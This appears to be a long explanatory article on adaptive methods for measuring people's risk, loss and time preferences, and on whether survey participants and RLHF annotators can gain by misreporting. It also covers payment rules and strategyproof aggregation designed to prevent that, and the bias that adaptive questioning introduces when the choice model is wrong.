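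### Recovering from a mistaken answer

DOSE can recover from a wrong answer, whereas simple bisection would permanently exclude the correct value. It also estimates $\mu$, which shows how much weight to give a person's answers. For example, three similar questions might each test, in effect, whether someone's $\lambda$ is above 2.3. The person is equally likely to be careful, with an error rate of 10%, or erratic, with an error rate of 40%. If all three answers are "above", Bayes's rule gives a 94% probability that $\lambda$ is above 2.3, and the probability that the person is careful rises from 50% to 72%. If one answer is "below" and the other two are "above", the probability that $\lambda$ is above 2.3 is only 68%, and the person is now 73% likely to be erratic, which lowers the weight of all three answers.

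DOSE asked only ten questions and never repeated one to the same person, which left few chances to detect contradictory answers. Its consistency estimates were therefore its least stable, with a correlation of 0.22 between two surveys of the same people about six months apart. Ahn and colleagues also had trouble estimating consistency reliably in their discounting experiments.

### A survey with every path worked out in advance

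The polling company YouGov ran the survey online in March and April 2015, and 1,465 of the 2,000 participants answered it again that autumn. Participants made ten choices about risk and loss, for which they started with $10 worth of points that they could lose. They also made ten choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. At the end, the researchers picked two parts of the survey at random and paid participants according to their answers in those parts. The average payment was $9, about three times what YouGov surveys usually pay.

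YouGov's software couldn't run the calculation between questions, so the researchers simulated every possible series of answers beforehand and stored the results as a tree. The first question is the same for everyone, and each later question depends on the answers so far. Ten questions with two possible answers each require a tree of 1,023 entries. Twenty would require more than a million, which is one reason to split the survey into two sets of ten.

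To keep the computation manageable, the researchers chose the questions using a coarse grid of 12 values for $\rho$, 20 for $\lambda$ and 4 for $\mu$, then estimated everyone's parameters afterward on a finer grid. They also limited the first four risk questions to gains, because an estimate of $\lambda$ is of little use until $\rho$ is reasonably well known.

With a tree, participants wait no longer than in an ordinary survey, and any survey platform that can route people between pages can use one. But the researchers have to choose the prior and the pool of questions before anyone answers. A team that needed to widen its prior partway through, as Ahn and colleagues did, would have to build a new tree.

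### Accuracy in old data and in simulations

Researchers can measure accuracy directly only with simulated people, because a real person's true $\lambda$ is unknown. For real people, they need a substitute for the true value.

Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE on data from two earlier laboratory experiments, in which 120 students had each answered the same 140 questions about gambles. They treated the estimate from all 140 answers as the truth and measured how close estimates from fewer answers came to it. DOSE picked one of the 140 questions, received the student's recorded answer, updated its estimate and picked again. After 20 questions, its estimates were on average 12% away from the full 140-question estimates, compared with 21–22% when the questions came in random order. Random order needed 45 questions to match DOSE's accuracy after 20 on loss aversion, and 55 on risk aversion.

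This is a proper baseline of random questions, drawn from a pool that other researchers had designed to measure the same traits. The estimated gain from choosing questions well is a factor of between two and three. But the 20 answers behind each short estimate are among the 140 that define the "truth", and both estimates use the same formula. If the formula describes a student wrongly, the short and long estimates can agree closely and both be wrong. The exercise also assumes that students would have given the same answers if the questions had come in a different order.

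The researchers simulated 10,000 participants with parameters like those of the students, so that they would know each participant's true parameters. They compared DOSE with two standard methods. In a price list, a person works down a table in which one option gets steadily better, and the row where they switch to it shows how much they value the other option. In a lottery menu, the person picks one of six gambles.

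| Trait and method | Average error | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion: DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 0.86 |
| Loss aversion: DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 0.91 |
| Loss aversion: two price lists | 36% | 0.65 |
| Risk aversion: DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 0.66 |
| Risk aversion: DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 0.79 |
| Risk aversion: price list | 37% | 0.45 |
| Risk aversion: lottery menu | 35% | 0.28 |

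DOSE's error with 20 questions is less than half that of the standard methods. Part of the difference arises because DOSE used more answers, since each price list yields only one switching point and the lottery menu yields a single choice. The simulated participants also followed DOSE's own formula apart from random mistakes, and real people may not.

Price lists also fail to produce an estimate for some people, which matters in surveys of the public. A person's answers to two lists can contradict each other so badly that no value of $\lambda$ fits them. This happened to 11% of the simulated participants, and to 37% of the real participants in another survey by the same team. People who scored low on tests of reasoning were the most likely to be left without an estimate. DOSE produces an estimate for everyone, although for someone who answers very erratically it may add little information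 to the prior.

### Stability, speed and reasoning ability

The respondents' true preferences are unknown, so the survey can only show whether the estimates stay similar over time, whether the questions are quick to answer, and whether the estimates are related to other known facts about the same people.

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) gives updated figures for stability. The correlation between DOSE estimates from the two surveys was 0.38 for loss aversion, 0.41 for risk aversion and 0.45 for patience, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 for two price lists and a question about investing in a risky project. DOSE is still not stable enough to put much weight on one person's result. Of the people it classified as loss tolerant in the first survey, 29% were classified as loss averse in the second.

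If a trait doesn't change and the errors in two measurements are unrelated, the measurements should correlate at roughly the square of each one's correlation with the truth. In the simulations, ten-question estimates of risk aversion had a correlation of 0.66 with the truth, so two such estimates should correlate at about 0.44, close to what the survey found. Noise in a ten-question measurement could therefore explain nearly all the instability in risk aversion. For loss aversion, the same calculation gives 0.74, about twice the observed correlation. Either attitudes to loss changed over the six months, or real people are harder to measure than the simulated ones. The comparison is rough, because the simulated participants resembled students rather than the public, but it suggests that the simulated accuracy for loss aversion is too high.

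The DOSE risk questions took a median of 115 seconds and the time questions 107, including instructions. The first price list and its instructions took 259 seconds. People in the top quarter on the reasoning test finished the price lists 34 seconds faster than people in the bottom quarter, but the two groups' times on DOSE did not clearly differ. The question about the risky project, a simpler method, was faster than both at 33 seconds.

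In the 2015 survey, people who scored higher on nine reasoning puzzles were less risk averse according to DOSE, with a correlation of −0.21. The correlation using the price lists was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the half of participants whom DOSE had rated as more consistent, however, the price lists also showed a clear negative correlation. Chapman and colleagues concluded that noise in the price lists had hidden a real relationship. That is plausible and would help explain why earlier studies disagreed. But a stronger correlation with a test score is weak evidence of accuracy, because a measure that partly picked up skill at answering surveys would also correlate more strongly.

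### Half of Americans accept losing bets

In the 2018 paper, an estimated 53% of Americans were loss tolerant and the median $\lambda$ was 0.98, whereas economists had long used a value of about 2. For the 2024 paper, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of another 1,000 adults, this time with a 20-question sequence for risk and loss, and gave nearly the same survey to students at the University of Pittsburgh.

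The most persuasive evidence comes from a single question that everyone saw, with no adaptive selection. Participants could accept an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, or take nothing. Under the formula, someone who accepts must have a $\lambda$ below $(10/12)^\rho$, which is less than 1 for any positive $\rho$. Sixty percent of the public accepted, compared with 28% of the students. Eighty-seven people who completed a prediction survey for experts had guessed 31% for students and 30% for the public, which was close for the students but half the actual rate for the public.

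Careless clicking doesn't explain well why the public was more willing than students to gamble when a loss was possible. If many participants had answered at random, the share accepting each gamble would have moved toward 50%. But in a similar question with no possible loss, 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of the students.

| How the researchers measured loss tolerance | US adults | Students |
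|---|---|---|
| Accepted the $10/$12 gamble | 60% | 28% |
| DOSE, 20 questions | 57% | 32% |
| DOSE, 10 questions | 47–55% | 16–22% |
| Price lists with a varying loss | 54% | 35% |
| Price lists with a varying sure amount | 42% | 23% |

Students and the public differ by about twenty points or more in every row, so the gap doesn't depend on adaptive questioning. The level is less certain, since the figures run from 42% to 60%, but "about half" is a fair summary.

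The lower figures from the shorter version of DOSE probably reflect its prior, which assumes considerable loss aversion, with an average $\lambda$ of 2.3. If someone's true value is slightly below 1, it takes several answers to bring the estimate down that far, and ten may not be enough. The surprising result is more credible because the prior biases estimates away from it. The same bias means that a short adaptive survey can misclassify people near a boundary, and these errors will tend to be in the same direction, toward the prior.

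Chapman and colleagues also point out that almost two-thirds of the main sample accepted at least one losing bet during the 20 questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a person who errs one time in ten and sees eight such bets has a 57% chance of accepting at least one by mistake.

The researchers then tried other utility functions, and loss tolerance was common under all of them, though the exact share varied. Anyone can refit the data this way because the survey records people's choices, even though DOSE selected the questions using the original function. For the 2015 survey, three functions gave loss-tolerant shares of 46% to 53%. For the 2020 survey, letting $\rho$ differ between gains and losses raised the share from 57% to 68%.

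They also used simulations to test how well the method works when it assumes the wrong utility function. DOSE chose questions and estimated parameters using an exponential function, while the simulated people followed the power function above. The rank correlation between the estimated and true parameters fell from 0.79 to 0.75 for risk aversion and stayed at about 0.9 for loss aversion. The two functions are similar, so this was a much milder error than assuming that a person weighs gains against losses when they follow some other rule.

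Another possible explanation is that the losses didn't feel like losses. Participants in the longer version started with $15 from the researchers, and people may gamble more freely with money they have just been given. If they had counted the $15 as part of every outcome, even the worst result would have been a gain. Participants don't seem to have done this, because a model built on that assumption predicted 59% of choices correctly, compared with 74% for the standard model. In the ten-question version, it predicted 54%, compared with 91%. Still, nobody could lose their own money in the survey, and people who will risk $12 of someone else's money may not be as willing to risk their rent or savings.

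There is some evidence that measured loss tolerance carries over to real-life behavior. Loss-tolerant participants gambled more, kept more of their investments in stocks, and had more often suffered a recent financial shock such as losing a job. The relationships are small. A one-standard-deviation increase in loss aversion went with about a tenth of a standard deviation less gambling, but DOSE's measure of risk aversion didn't predict gambling. These correlations suggest that the ranking of people by $\lambda$ is meaningful, but they can't confirm that half the population has a $\lambda$ below 1, because doubling everyone's $\lambda$ would leave the correlations unchanged.

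Few researchers had noticed loss tolerance before, partly because most had studied students and partly because of the questions they asked. An earlier study of a general population, which reported a median $\lambda$ of 2.38, offered participants 56 gambles. None of them lost money on average, so even a strongly loss-tolerant person could not show it. DOSE's pool included very bad bets, and the algorithm offered them to people whose earlier answers suggested they might accept. A fixed list has to leave out most questions that researchers expect to be relevant to only a few people, and that expectation may be wrong.

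### Borrowing strength from other people's answers

DOSE estimates each person's preferences separately, without using the other 1,999 participants' answers. *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) describes a method called DEEP that uses everyone's answers to improve each individual's estimate. It combines adaptive questions with a statistical technique common in market research.

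The technique is a hierarchical prior. In place of a fixed prior, the researcher assumes that people's parameters are spread around a population average,

$$w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(w_0, D),$$

where $w_i$ stands for the parameters of person $i$, and estimates the average $w_0$ and the spread $D$ from the data along with everything else. Each person's estimate then moves toward the average, and it moves further when that person's own answers are less informative.

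The city grant gives a simple case. Suppose residents' fairness weights average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one resident's own answers point to 0.9. If those answers are noisy, with a standard error of 0.2, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{0.9/0.2^2 + 0.5/0.1^2}{1/0.2^2 + 1/0.1^2} = 0.58.$$

If the resident answers more questions and the standard error falls to 0.05, the estimate becomes 0.82. Pulling estimates toward the city average reduces the average error across residents, because most extreme results from a few noisy answers are flukes. It works worst for residents who really do hold unusual views, since a short interview can't distinguish their views from flukes. A market researcher may find this acceptable, but a city that wants to hear from minorities might prefer to ask them more questions.

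DEEP uses other participants' answers to improve each person's estimates only after everyone has finished. While people are answering, it chooses questions using a fixed and very weak prior, because re-estimating the whole population between questions would cause long delays. Like DOSE, it can run from a stored table of paths, with 65,535 rows for its 16 risk questions and 1,048,575 for its 20 time questions. It picks the question expected to make the posterior most sharply peaked around the most probable parameter values, a criterion that is quicker to compute than expected information gain.

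Toubia and colleagues compared DEEP with price lists in an online experiment with about 550 people. Before seeing either method, participants put a price on eight gambles, or named the sums that would make eight pairs of earlier and later payments equally attractive. The researchers then tested how well each method's estimates predicted those answers. For risk, DEEP predicted significantly more accurately and took about as long as the price lists. For time preferences, the two methods predicted equally well, but DEEP was significantly faster, using 20 choices where the price lists used 75. DEEP took less than three minutes on average for either type of preference.

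We can learn little about adaptive questions from the risk result, because only DEEP used the hierarchical prior. The researchers calculated the price-list estimates directly from the rows where each person switched, so DEEP's advantage could come from better estimation, better questions or both. The comparison for time preferences is fairer because they applied the prior to both methods. There, the adaptive questions saved time but didn't improve the predictions. Neither comparison included questions drawn at random. Both measured prediction rather than accuracy against a known truth, since the price someone names for a gamble is a noisy answer.

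DEEP's estimates of loss aversion averaged around 2, as in most earlier work. This is further evidence that adaptive questioning alone does not make people look loss tolerant, although DEEP tested online workers and used different gambles from DOSE.

In a later survey of 244 homeowners, DEEP's estimates showed that people who owed more on their mortgage than their home was worth discounted the future more steeply than other homeowners and had a stronger bias toward immediate payments. A standard method used in the same survey showed no difference between the two groups. Greater precision could explain why only DEEP detected one, but a single survey of this size can't rule out chance.

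## Experiments on whether participants steer the questions

Adaptive questions give participants in paid experiments a motive to lie early on, because a false answer can lead to later questions that offer more money. A procedure is incentive compatible if respondents do best by answering truthfully, and many adaptive procedures are not incentive compatible.

People can lie to influence what a city or an AI developer does with their answers, even if everyone gets the same questions in the same order. This is a different problem from lying to influence which questions they get, and a payment rule that prevents one may not prevent the other.

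### When an early lie pays

In *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, Echenique and Prasad (2019) illustrate the problem with a two-question experiment. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a participant thinks rain is tomorrow. The participant puts the chance at 0.3 and cares only about average winnings.

In the first question, the participant can have $1 if it rains or $1 if it stays dry. If the participant bets on dry weather, the experimenter learns only that they think it is more likely than rain. To find out how much more likely, the experimenter then asks a second question, which offers only $0.75 for the event the participant chose and $1.50 for the other event. The experimenter then picks one of the two questions at random and pays the participant according to the bet they chose in it.

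| Strategy | First choice | Expected value | Second choice | Expected value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | $1 if dry | $0.70 | $0.75 if dry | $0.525 | $0.6125 |
| Manipulating | $1 if it rains | $0.30 | $1.50 if dry | $1.05 | $0.675 |

The lie costs the participant 40 cents on the first question and gains them 52.5 cents on the second, so their expected earnings rise by 10%. It would also lead the experimenter to conclude that the participant puts the chance of rain between one half and two thirds, when truthful answers would have shown that they put it below one third.

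Anyone who puts the chance of dry weather between 50% and 80% does better by lying here. Above 80%, the loss on the first question is too large for lying to be worthwhile. If the experimenter paid only for the second question, the lie would cost nothing and would double this participant's expected earnings.

### Payment rules that protect the estimate

Binary search has the same weakness. Suppose an experimenter uses it to find the sure amount, between $1 and $7, that a participant values as much as a gamble paying $3 on average. The participant again cares only about averages. If they answer truthfully, the search offers $4, then $2, then $3, and they take the $4, the gamble and the $3, which are worth $3.33 on average. If they pretend the gamble is worth $5 to them, the search offers $4, then $6, then $5, and they take the gamble, the $6 and the $5, which are worth $4.67 on average. Paying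 out only the last question would make the problem worse, because the participant could pretend to value the gamble at $7 and collect $7.

Echenique and Prasad propose a payment that depends only on the amount where the search ends. The participant receives that amount with a probability that falls steeply as the amount rises, and otherwise plays the gamble. Participants still gain a little by overstating their value by one step, but they don't gain by overstating it further. An experimenter who expects this exaggeration can correct for it and place the true value within an interval two steps wide. The search stays fast, since halving the error takes about one more question.

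The proof requires the probabilities to fall steeply. With ten possible amounts, each probability must be less than a twentieth of the one before, so a participant whose search ends on the fifth amount has less than one chance in 160,000 of receiving it. A more gradual decline may also work, but the proof doesn't cover it. Real participants seem unlikely to adjust their answers to differences that small.

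A second result concerns beliefs about $n$ possible events. The experimenter could search for the probability of each event separately, but if the last question determines the payment, participants will claim that the last event is almost certain. Echenique and Prasad avoid this with a scoring rule, a formula that pays for a forecast in such a way that an honest forecast earns the most on average. Under the spherical rule, someone who states the probabilities $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n$ receives

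$$S_i(\beta)=\frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \beta_j^2}}$$

if event $i$ happens. The participant who puts rain at 0.3 can expect 0.762 from an honest forecast, 0.707 from claiming that both events are equally likely, and 0.700 from claiming to be certain of dry weather.

Participants never state these numbers. Each question offers two payment schedules, one for each of two beliefs that are still consistent with the earlier answers, and the experimenter pays out the last choice. An early lie leads the search toward wrong beliefs, and by the participant's own estimate the schedules for those beliefs pay less. With high probability, the procedure finds an honest participant's beliefs to within an error of $\varepsilon$, and leaves no participant able to gain more than $\tau$ by lying, after a number of questions on the order of

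$$n^{3/2}\log n\cdot\max\left\{\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{1}{\tau}\right\}.$$

Searching event by event takes on the order of $n\log(n/\varepsilon)$ questions, so protecting against lying multiplies the number by roughly $\sqrt{n}\log n$. This increase is modest only when there are few events.

The theorem assumes that participants never make mistakes. The procedure discards every belief that conflicts with any answer, so unlike Bayesian updating, it can't recover from a careless choice. The experimenter also has to see which event happens in order to pay participants.

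For preferences in general, Echenique and Prasad offer only a much slower method. The experimenter matches each possible set of parameters with an outcome that a person with those parameters would like best. The participant compares the current favorite with each of the other outcomes in turn and receives the final winner. Lying can only replace the winner with an outcome the participant likes less. But the experimenter has to go through every set of parameters, and six parameters with ten possible values each make a million sets.

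### What participants did in the BROAD experiment

Ray, Golovin, Krause and Camerer tested whether people steer the questions, using BROAD, their adaptive method for distinguishing between theories of risky choice. Fifty-seven people at the University of California, Los Angeles answered 30 adaptive questions each. Every question offered two gambles, each with three possible outcomes ranging from a loss of $20 to a gain of $50. The computer chose each question from 31,626 pairs of gambles. BROAD compared six theories. In the simplest, people maximize their average winnings. The others were a standard form of expected utility theory, two versions of prospect theory, and two theories in which people also care about how spread out and how lopsided the outcomes are. Participants started with $20, and the researchers paid them for one randomly chosen answer.

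The researchers also calculated how much a participant trying to maximize average winnings could gain by knowing in advance which question would follow every possible answer. Ten questions allow 1,024 sequences of answers, and the best of them earned about 8% more than choosing the better gamble each time. The gain is small because every lie lowers average winnings on that question, and a late lie leaves few questions to improve. BROAD picked the wrong theory in 68 of the 1,024 cases, and ordinary misclassification would explain some of those.

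The 8% gain applies to one kind of participant in one design. In the price list above, the gain was 40% because the participant could see which answer would raise the next offer.

Of the 57 participants, 27 received the usual instructions. The other 30 learned that an algorithm was using their answers to choose later questions, that they might get better gambles later if they began by choosing ones they disliked, and that they were free to try this. Most said they hadn't tried, and those who had tried described no method that worked. The informed group earned $9.00 on average and the uninformed group $9.44.

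The earnings comparison is weak evidence because each person's earnings depended on the outcome of one gamble and so varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than $9 in both groups. An 8% gain would be about 75 cents, while the standard error of the difference between the groups is about $2.50. The researchers would have needed roughly 2,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a gain.

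The other checks are more informative. Someone working out a strategy should be slow on the early questions and speed up later, but response times were similar in the two groups. A manipulator should also look like one type of person at first and another toward the end, when there is less to gain from lying. Simulated manipulators clearly showed this pattern, but the real participants didn't. Together with the self-reports, these checks suggest that people choosing between complicated gambles can't work out how to exploit the algorithm, even with a strong hint.

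Telling people about the algorithm may also have changed how they chose. BROAD classified more of the informed group as maximizing average winnings, and some participants said they did this because they knew an algorithm was changing the choices they were offered. The overall difference in classifications between the groups was not statistically significant, so this could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the disclosure changed the behavior the researchers were trying to measure, even though no participants steered the questions.

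### Steering familiar systems

People are better at steering systems they use every day. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the experiment. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half knew only that the researchers would use their behavior to learn about people's musical tastes. After a warm-up session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned.

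People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time. Expecting personal recommendations also changed behavior on almost every measure. The algorithm worked the same way whichever description people read, so the differences came from what they believed about it. In a survey afterward, nearly half said they adapt their behavior to recommendation algorithms in daily life. Some ignore things they like so that a platform won't show them too much similar content.

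People who press "like" more often because the algorithm uses their responses aren't lying, and they may even help it learn. People who ignore a song they enjoy come much closer to giving the false early answer in the betting example. In both cases, the same taste in music produces different responses depending on what the person believes about the algorithm, and an ordinary choice model has no parameter for that belief.

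Paid online workers also steer questions when the rule is obvious. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite evidence that many Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answer screening questions falsely to get better-paid work, for example by claiming to own a device that a task requires. They can see without any calculation that they need to answer "yes" to get the task. An interview that repeatedly asks a resident to trade fairness against total benefit is more like these screening questions than like BROAD's three-outcome gambles, so BROAD's reassuring result may not carry over to it.

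### Remedies and what they cost

Chapman and colleagues didn't tell participants in their DOSE survey that the questions were adaptive, and relied partly on them not noticing. They also kept the sequence short and capped the top prize at $7 in every second risk question to make steering harder. They thought manipulation was unlikely under these conditions, but suggested remedies for studies with higher stakes.

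The simplest way to remove the incentive to steer is to draw the paid question from the whole set of possible questions after the adaptive sequence is over. If the participant has already answered it, that answer counts, and if not, they answer it then. Participants gain nothing by steering because their earlier answers can't affect which question the researchers draw. Ray and colleagues suggested much the same for BROAD. The drawback is that with 31,626 possible questions, a participant's 30 adaptive answers would together have only about one chance in a thousand of determining the payment, which makes the adaptive questions almost hypothetical.

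Alternatively, the researchers can use the answers to estimate the participant's parameters, have a computer use the estimate to make a new choice for them, and pay out that choice. Every answer then affects how well the computer chooses. But Chapman and colleagues point out that this is incentive compatible only if the model of preferences is right. For example, a resident who cares only about the poorest district has no true fairness weight. They would want the computer to use whichever weight favored that district, and honest answers might not produce that weight.

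The third suggestion is to add manipulation, with its own prior, to the theories that the procedure compares, and to let DOSE choose questions that would reveal it. This doesn't change the payments, but it leaves the motive to lie in place, uses up questions that could have measured preferences, and requires the researcher to specify in advance how a manipulator would behave.

Ray and colleagues also proposed making early questions more likely to be paid out, since those are the ones participants can gain by lying on. In the two-question example, if the experimenter pays out the first question with a probability above 60%, every participant does best by answering truthfully, whatever they believe about the weather. However, this weakens the incentive to think carefully about the later questions, which are usually the hardest in an adaptive design.

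### Steering the outcome when the questions are fixed

All these remedies except detecting manipulators change how participants earn money from their answers. Such changes help little when respondents care what an AI system will do but aren't paid for particular answers.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three residents have fairness weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the last one reports 0.9. The city's average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which is what that resident wanted. The order and choice of questions play no part in this.

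Developers of language models face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's comparisons. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyze annotators who each receive a predetermined set of comparisons, so none of them can steer the questions. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

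One of their examples, with labels added, has two annotators and two styles of chatbot. One annotator cares only about helpfulness and the other only about tact. Style A scores 0.5 on each quality, while style B scores 0.75 on helpfulness and 0 on tact. A developer who adds up the annotators' values picks A, which totals 1 to B's 0.75. But if the annotator who cares about helpfulness pretends to dislike tact just as strongly, style A appears to be worth nothing to them, its total falls to 0.5, and the developer picks B. The annotator who lied gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5.

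Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody really cares about. They also prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one that nobody can manipulate, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, which is 1% for 100 annotators. The proof uses a theorem about voting, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and both kinds of rule can produce very bad results for everybody else.

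Their way out is to assume that the developer can adjust every relevant feature of the system independently, and then to use medians. Among the three residents, the median weight stays at 0.5 whether the last one reports 0.6 or 0.9. The proposed method estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the system that does best under a pessimistic reading of the remaining uncertainty. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per annotator, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss of welfare is at most on the order of

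$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible systems. The second term grows with the number of annotators. For 100 annotators and ten features, bringing it down to 0.1 would take about ten million comparisons from each of them, if the constants are ignored. This is an upper bound and the method may do much better in practice, but it gives little assurance at realistic sample sizes.

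The guarantee also depends on the questions being fixed. Each annotator's comparisons have to cover the full range of systems the developer might build, and in the proof annotators can't influence that coverage, because their answers don't affect which questions they see. In an adaptive design, answers do affect later questions, and the algorithm is also designed to concentrate on a narrow range of them. An annotator could then steer the questions to influence the outcome, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

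### Counting votes without counting strength

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how a developer should combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They treat each of the system's decisions as a choice between two options. If the developer counts only which option each person prefers, and not how strongly, nobody can gain by exaggerating. Any such rule is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely. One such rule picks a person at random for each decision and follows their preference. The developer can train a single model that matches this rule's average effect, either exactly or as closely as desired.

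The drawback of the random rule is that it gives strong preferences no more weight than weak ones. If 99 people slightly prefer one option and a single person would suffer greatly from it, the rule chooses that option 99 times in 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of welfare has no upper limit. They then calculated the loss from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. In all four datasets the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because the extreme pattern behind the worst case didn't occur. The calculation assumed that people's recorded choices were honest, so it measures how much welfare is lost by using a rule that protects against lying, not how much people lie.

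Their analysis also covers ordinary RLHF, which pools labels without recording who gave them. Under their assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on people as one that answers each question by copying a randomly chosen annotator's choice. The method is strategyproof if annotators always choose the reply they prefer, but not if their responses are noisy. An annotator who slightly prefers one reply might choose it 60% of the time, and could gain by choosing it every time. It's debatable whether that is manipulation. If the other 40% are slips, the annotator is only being more careful, but if the 60% expresses a weak preference, they are overstating it.

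The result depends on what the developer does with the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a case in which pooling the labels does give participants a reason to lie.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that when annotators differ in ways the developer can't see, standard training implicitly ranks replies by Borda count. This voting rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose three annotators rank reply B first, A second and C last, while two rank A first, B second and C last. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer A falsely rank B below C, B drops to 6 points and A wins. Annotators can benefit from ranking a close rival falsely low here because the developer wants only the highest-scoring reply.

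*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls strict strategyproofness too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Hao and Duan keep truthfulness by giving more weight to workers whose earlier reports proved accurate. Over $T$ rounds, the accumulated shortfall of their method grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, whereas with a median or standard weighting it can grow in proportion to $T$. But their workers report on matters such as traffic jams, which road sensors can later confirm, and no sensor can confirm how much weight a resident gives to fairness.

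These results cover when lying would benefit participants, but not how many annotators would lie. Someone who earns a flat fee for comparing chatbot replies may not care how the chatbot turns out. But developers would want to consult residents, patients and campaign groups about values, and these people often will care. Estimating each person's consistency, as DOSE does, doesn't protect against lying, because someone who consistently exaggerates looks like an especially reliable respondent.

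An adaptive interview could still supply the votes for a rule like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues describe. The city would estimate each resident's fairness weight from a few questions, predict how that resident would vote on every spending decision, and count the predicted votes. A resident would then have no reason to steer the questions or the outcome, provided that honest answers led to the right predictions. But honest answers may lead to wrong ones. If the city pulls uncertain estimates toward the average, as hierarchical priors do, a resident whose true weight is 0.9 may have to exaggerate to have their votes predicted correctly. And if the choice model is wrong, honest answers can produce votes that the resident would not have cast.

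## A simulated preference experiment run with the wrong model

If the choice model is misspecified, even honest answers can produce a misleading fairness weight, and adaptive design can make the error worse because it uses the same wrong model to choose the questions. Researchers who choose questions at random at least fit the model to a representative sample of the situations they want to predict, whereas adaptive design selects the questions that would be most informative if the model were right, and those may all come from one end of the range.

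Researchers mostly study this problem with simulated respondents, whose true decision rule they know.

### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Suppose a researcher shows a resident one spending plan at a time and asks them to put a number on how much they value it. The plans differ only in fairness, with scores $x$ from 0 to 1. This resident cares little about small improvements in fairness and a great deal about complete fairness, so their answer is $y = x^2$, plus random variation. The researcher assumes value rises in proportion to fairness, $y = cx$, and wants to estimate the slope $c$.

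If the questions cover the range evenly, the best-fitting slope is

$$c = \frac{\int_0^1 x\cdot x^2\,dx}{\int_0^1 x^2\,dx} = \frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75,$$

and the mean squared error over all plans is

$$\int_0^1 (x^2-0.75x)^2\,dx = 0.0125.$$

An adaptive rule chooses very different questions. If the random variation has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ everywhere, an answer at $x$ adds $x^2/\sigma^2$ to the precision of the slope (one divided by its variance). This is largest at $x=1$, whatever the resident has said so far, so every question is about a perfectly fair plan. The resident values such a plan at 1, so the estimated slope is 1, and the mean squared error rises to

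$$\int_0^1 (x^2-x)^2\,dx = 0.0333.$$

For a plan with a fairness score of 0.5, the line now predicts a value of 0.5, twice the true value of 0.25.

The researcher can't detect the problem from the answers, because a line with a slope of 1 fits every answer at $x=1$ apart from random variation. The researcher also becomes confident faster than with random questions. The average of $x^2$ over the whole range is one third, so each question at $x=1$ adds three times as much precision as a random question does on average.

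If the researcher had assumed the correct curve, $y = cx^2$, the adaptive rule would still have put every question at $x=1$. The estimate would again have been $c=1$, but the predictions would have been right for every plan. One-sided questions do no harm when the model is right, because the formula also predicts correctly over the range the researcher never asked about.

### Active learning bias

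In their 2022 paper, Sloman and colleagues use a similar line and curve to introduce active learning bias. They compare the adaptive estimate, $\hat\theta_{\text{adaptive}}$, with $\theta^*$, the parameter values that predict best across all the situations of interest. If $L$ is a measure of prediction error, the bias is present when, after many questions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat\theta_{\text{adaptive}})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta^*)\big].$$

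The size of the bias is the left side divided by the right side, minus one. In the straight-line example, with squared error as the measure, the bias is $0.0333/0.0125 - 1 = 1.67$. The benchmark is the best the wrong model can do, so the bias excludes any error that would remain even with perfectly representative questions.

They first looked for the bias in simulations where the true curve was a quadratic over a range from 0 to 100. They ran 1,000 experiments of 100 questions each and fitted a line, a quadratic and a cubic. With the quadratic and the cubic, adaptive questions reduced the error faster than random ones, and both ended at the same level. With the line, adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones. The cubic's unnecessary term did no lasting harm, so it seems safer to include a doubtful term than to leave out a real one.

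The bias was larger when the model was further from the truth. The questions were equally one-sided however wrong the model was, because when a model is linear in its parameters and the noise is constant, the best questions don't depend on the answers and the researcher can choose them all in advance. But a worse model filled in the rest of the range less accurately, which made the bias larger. Sloman and colleagues had expected a larger bias because they thought a worse model would choose worse questions.

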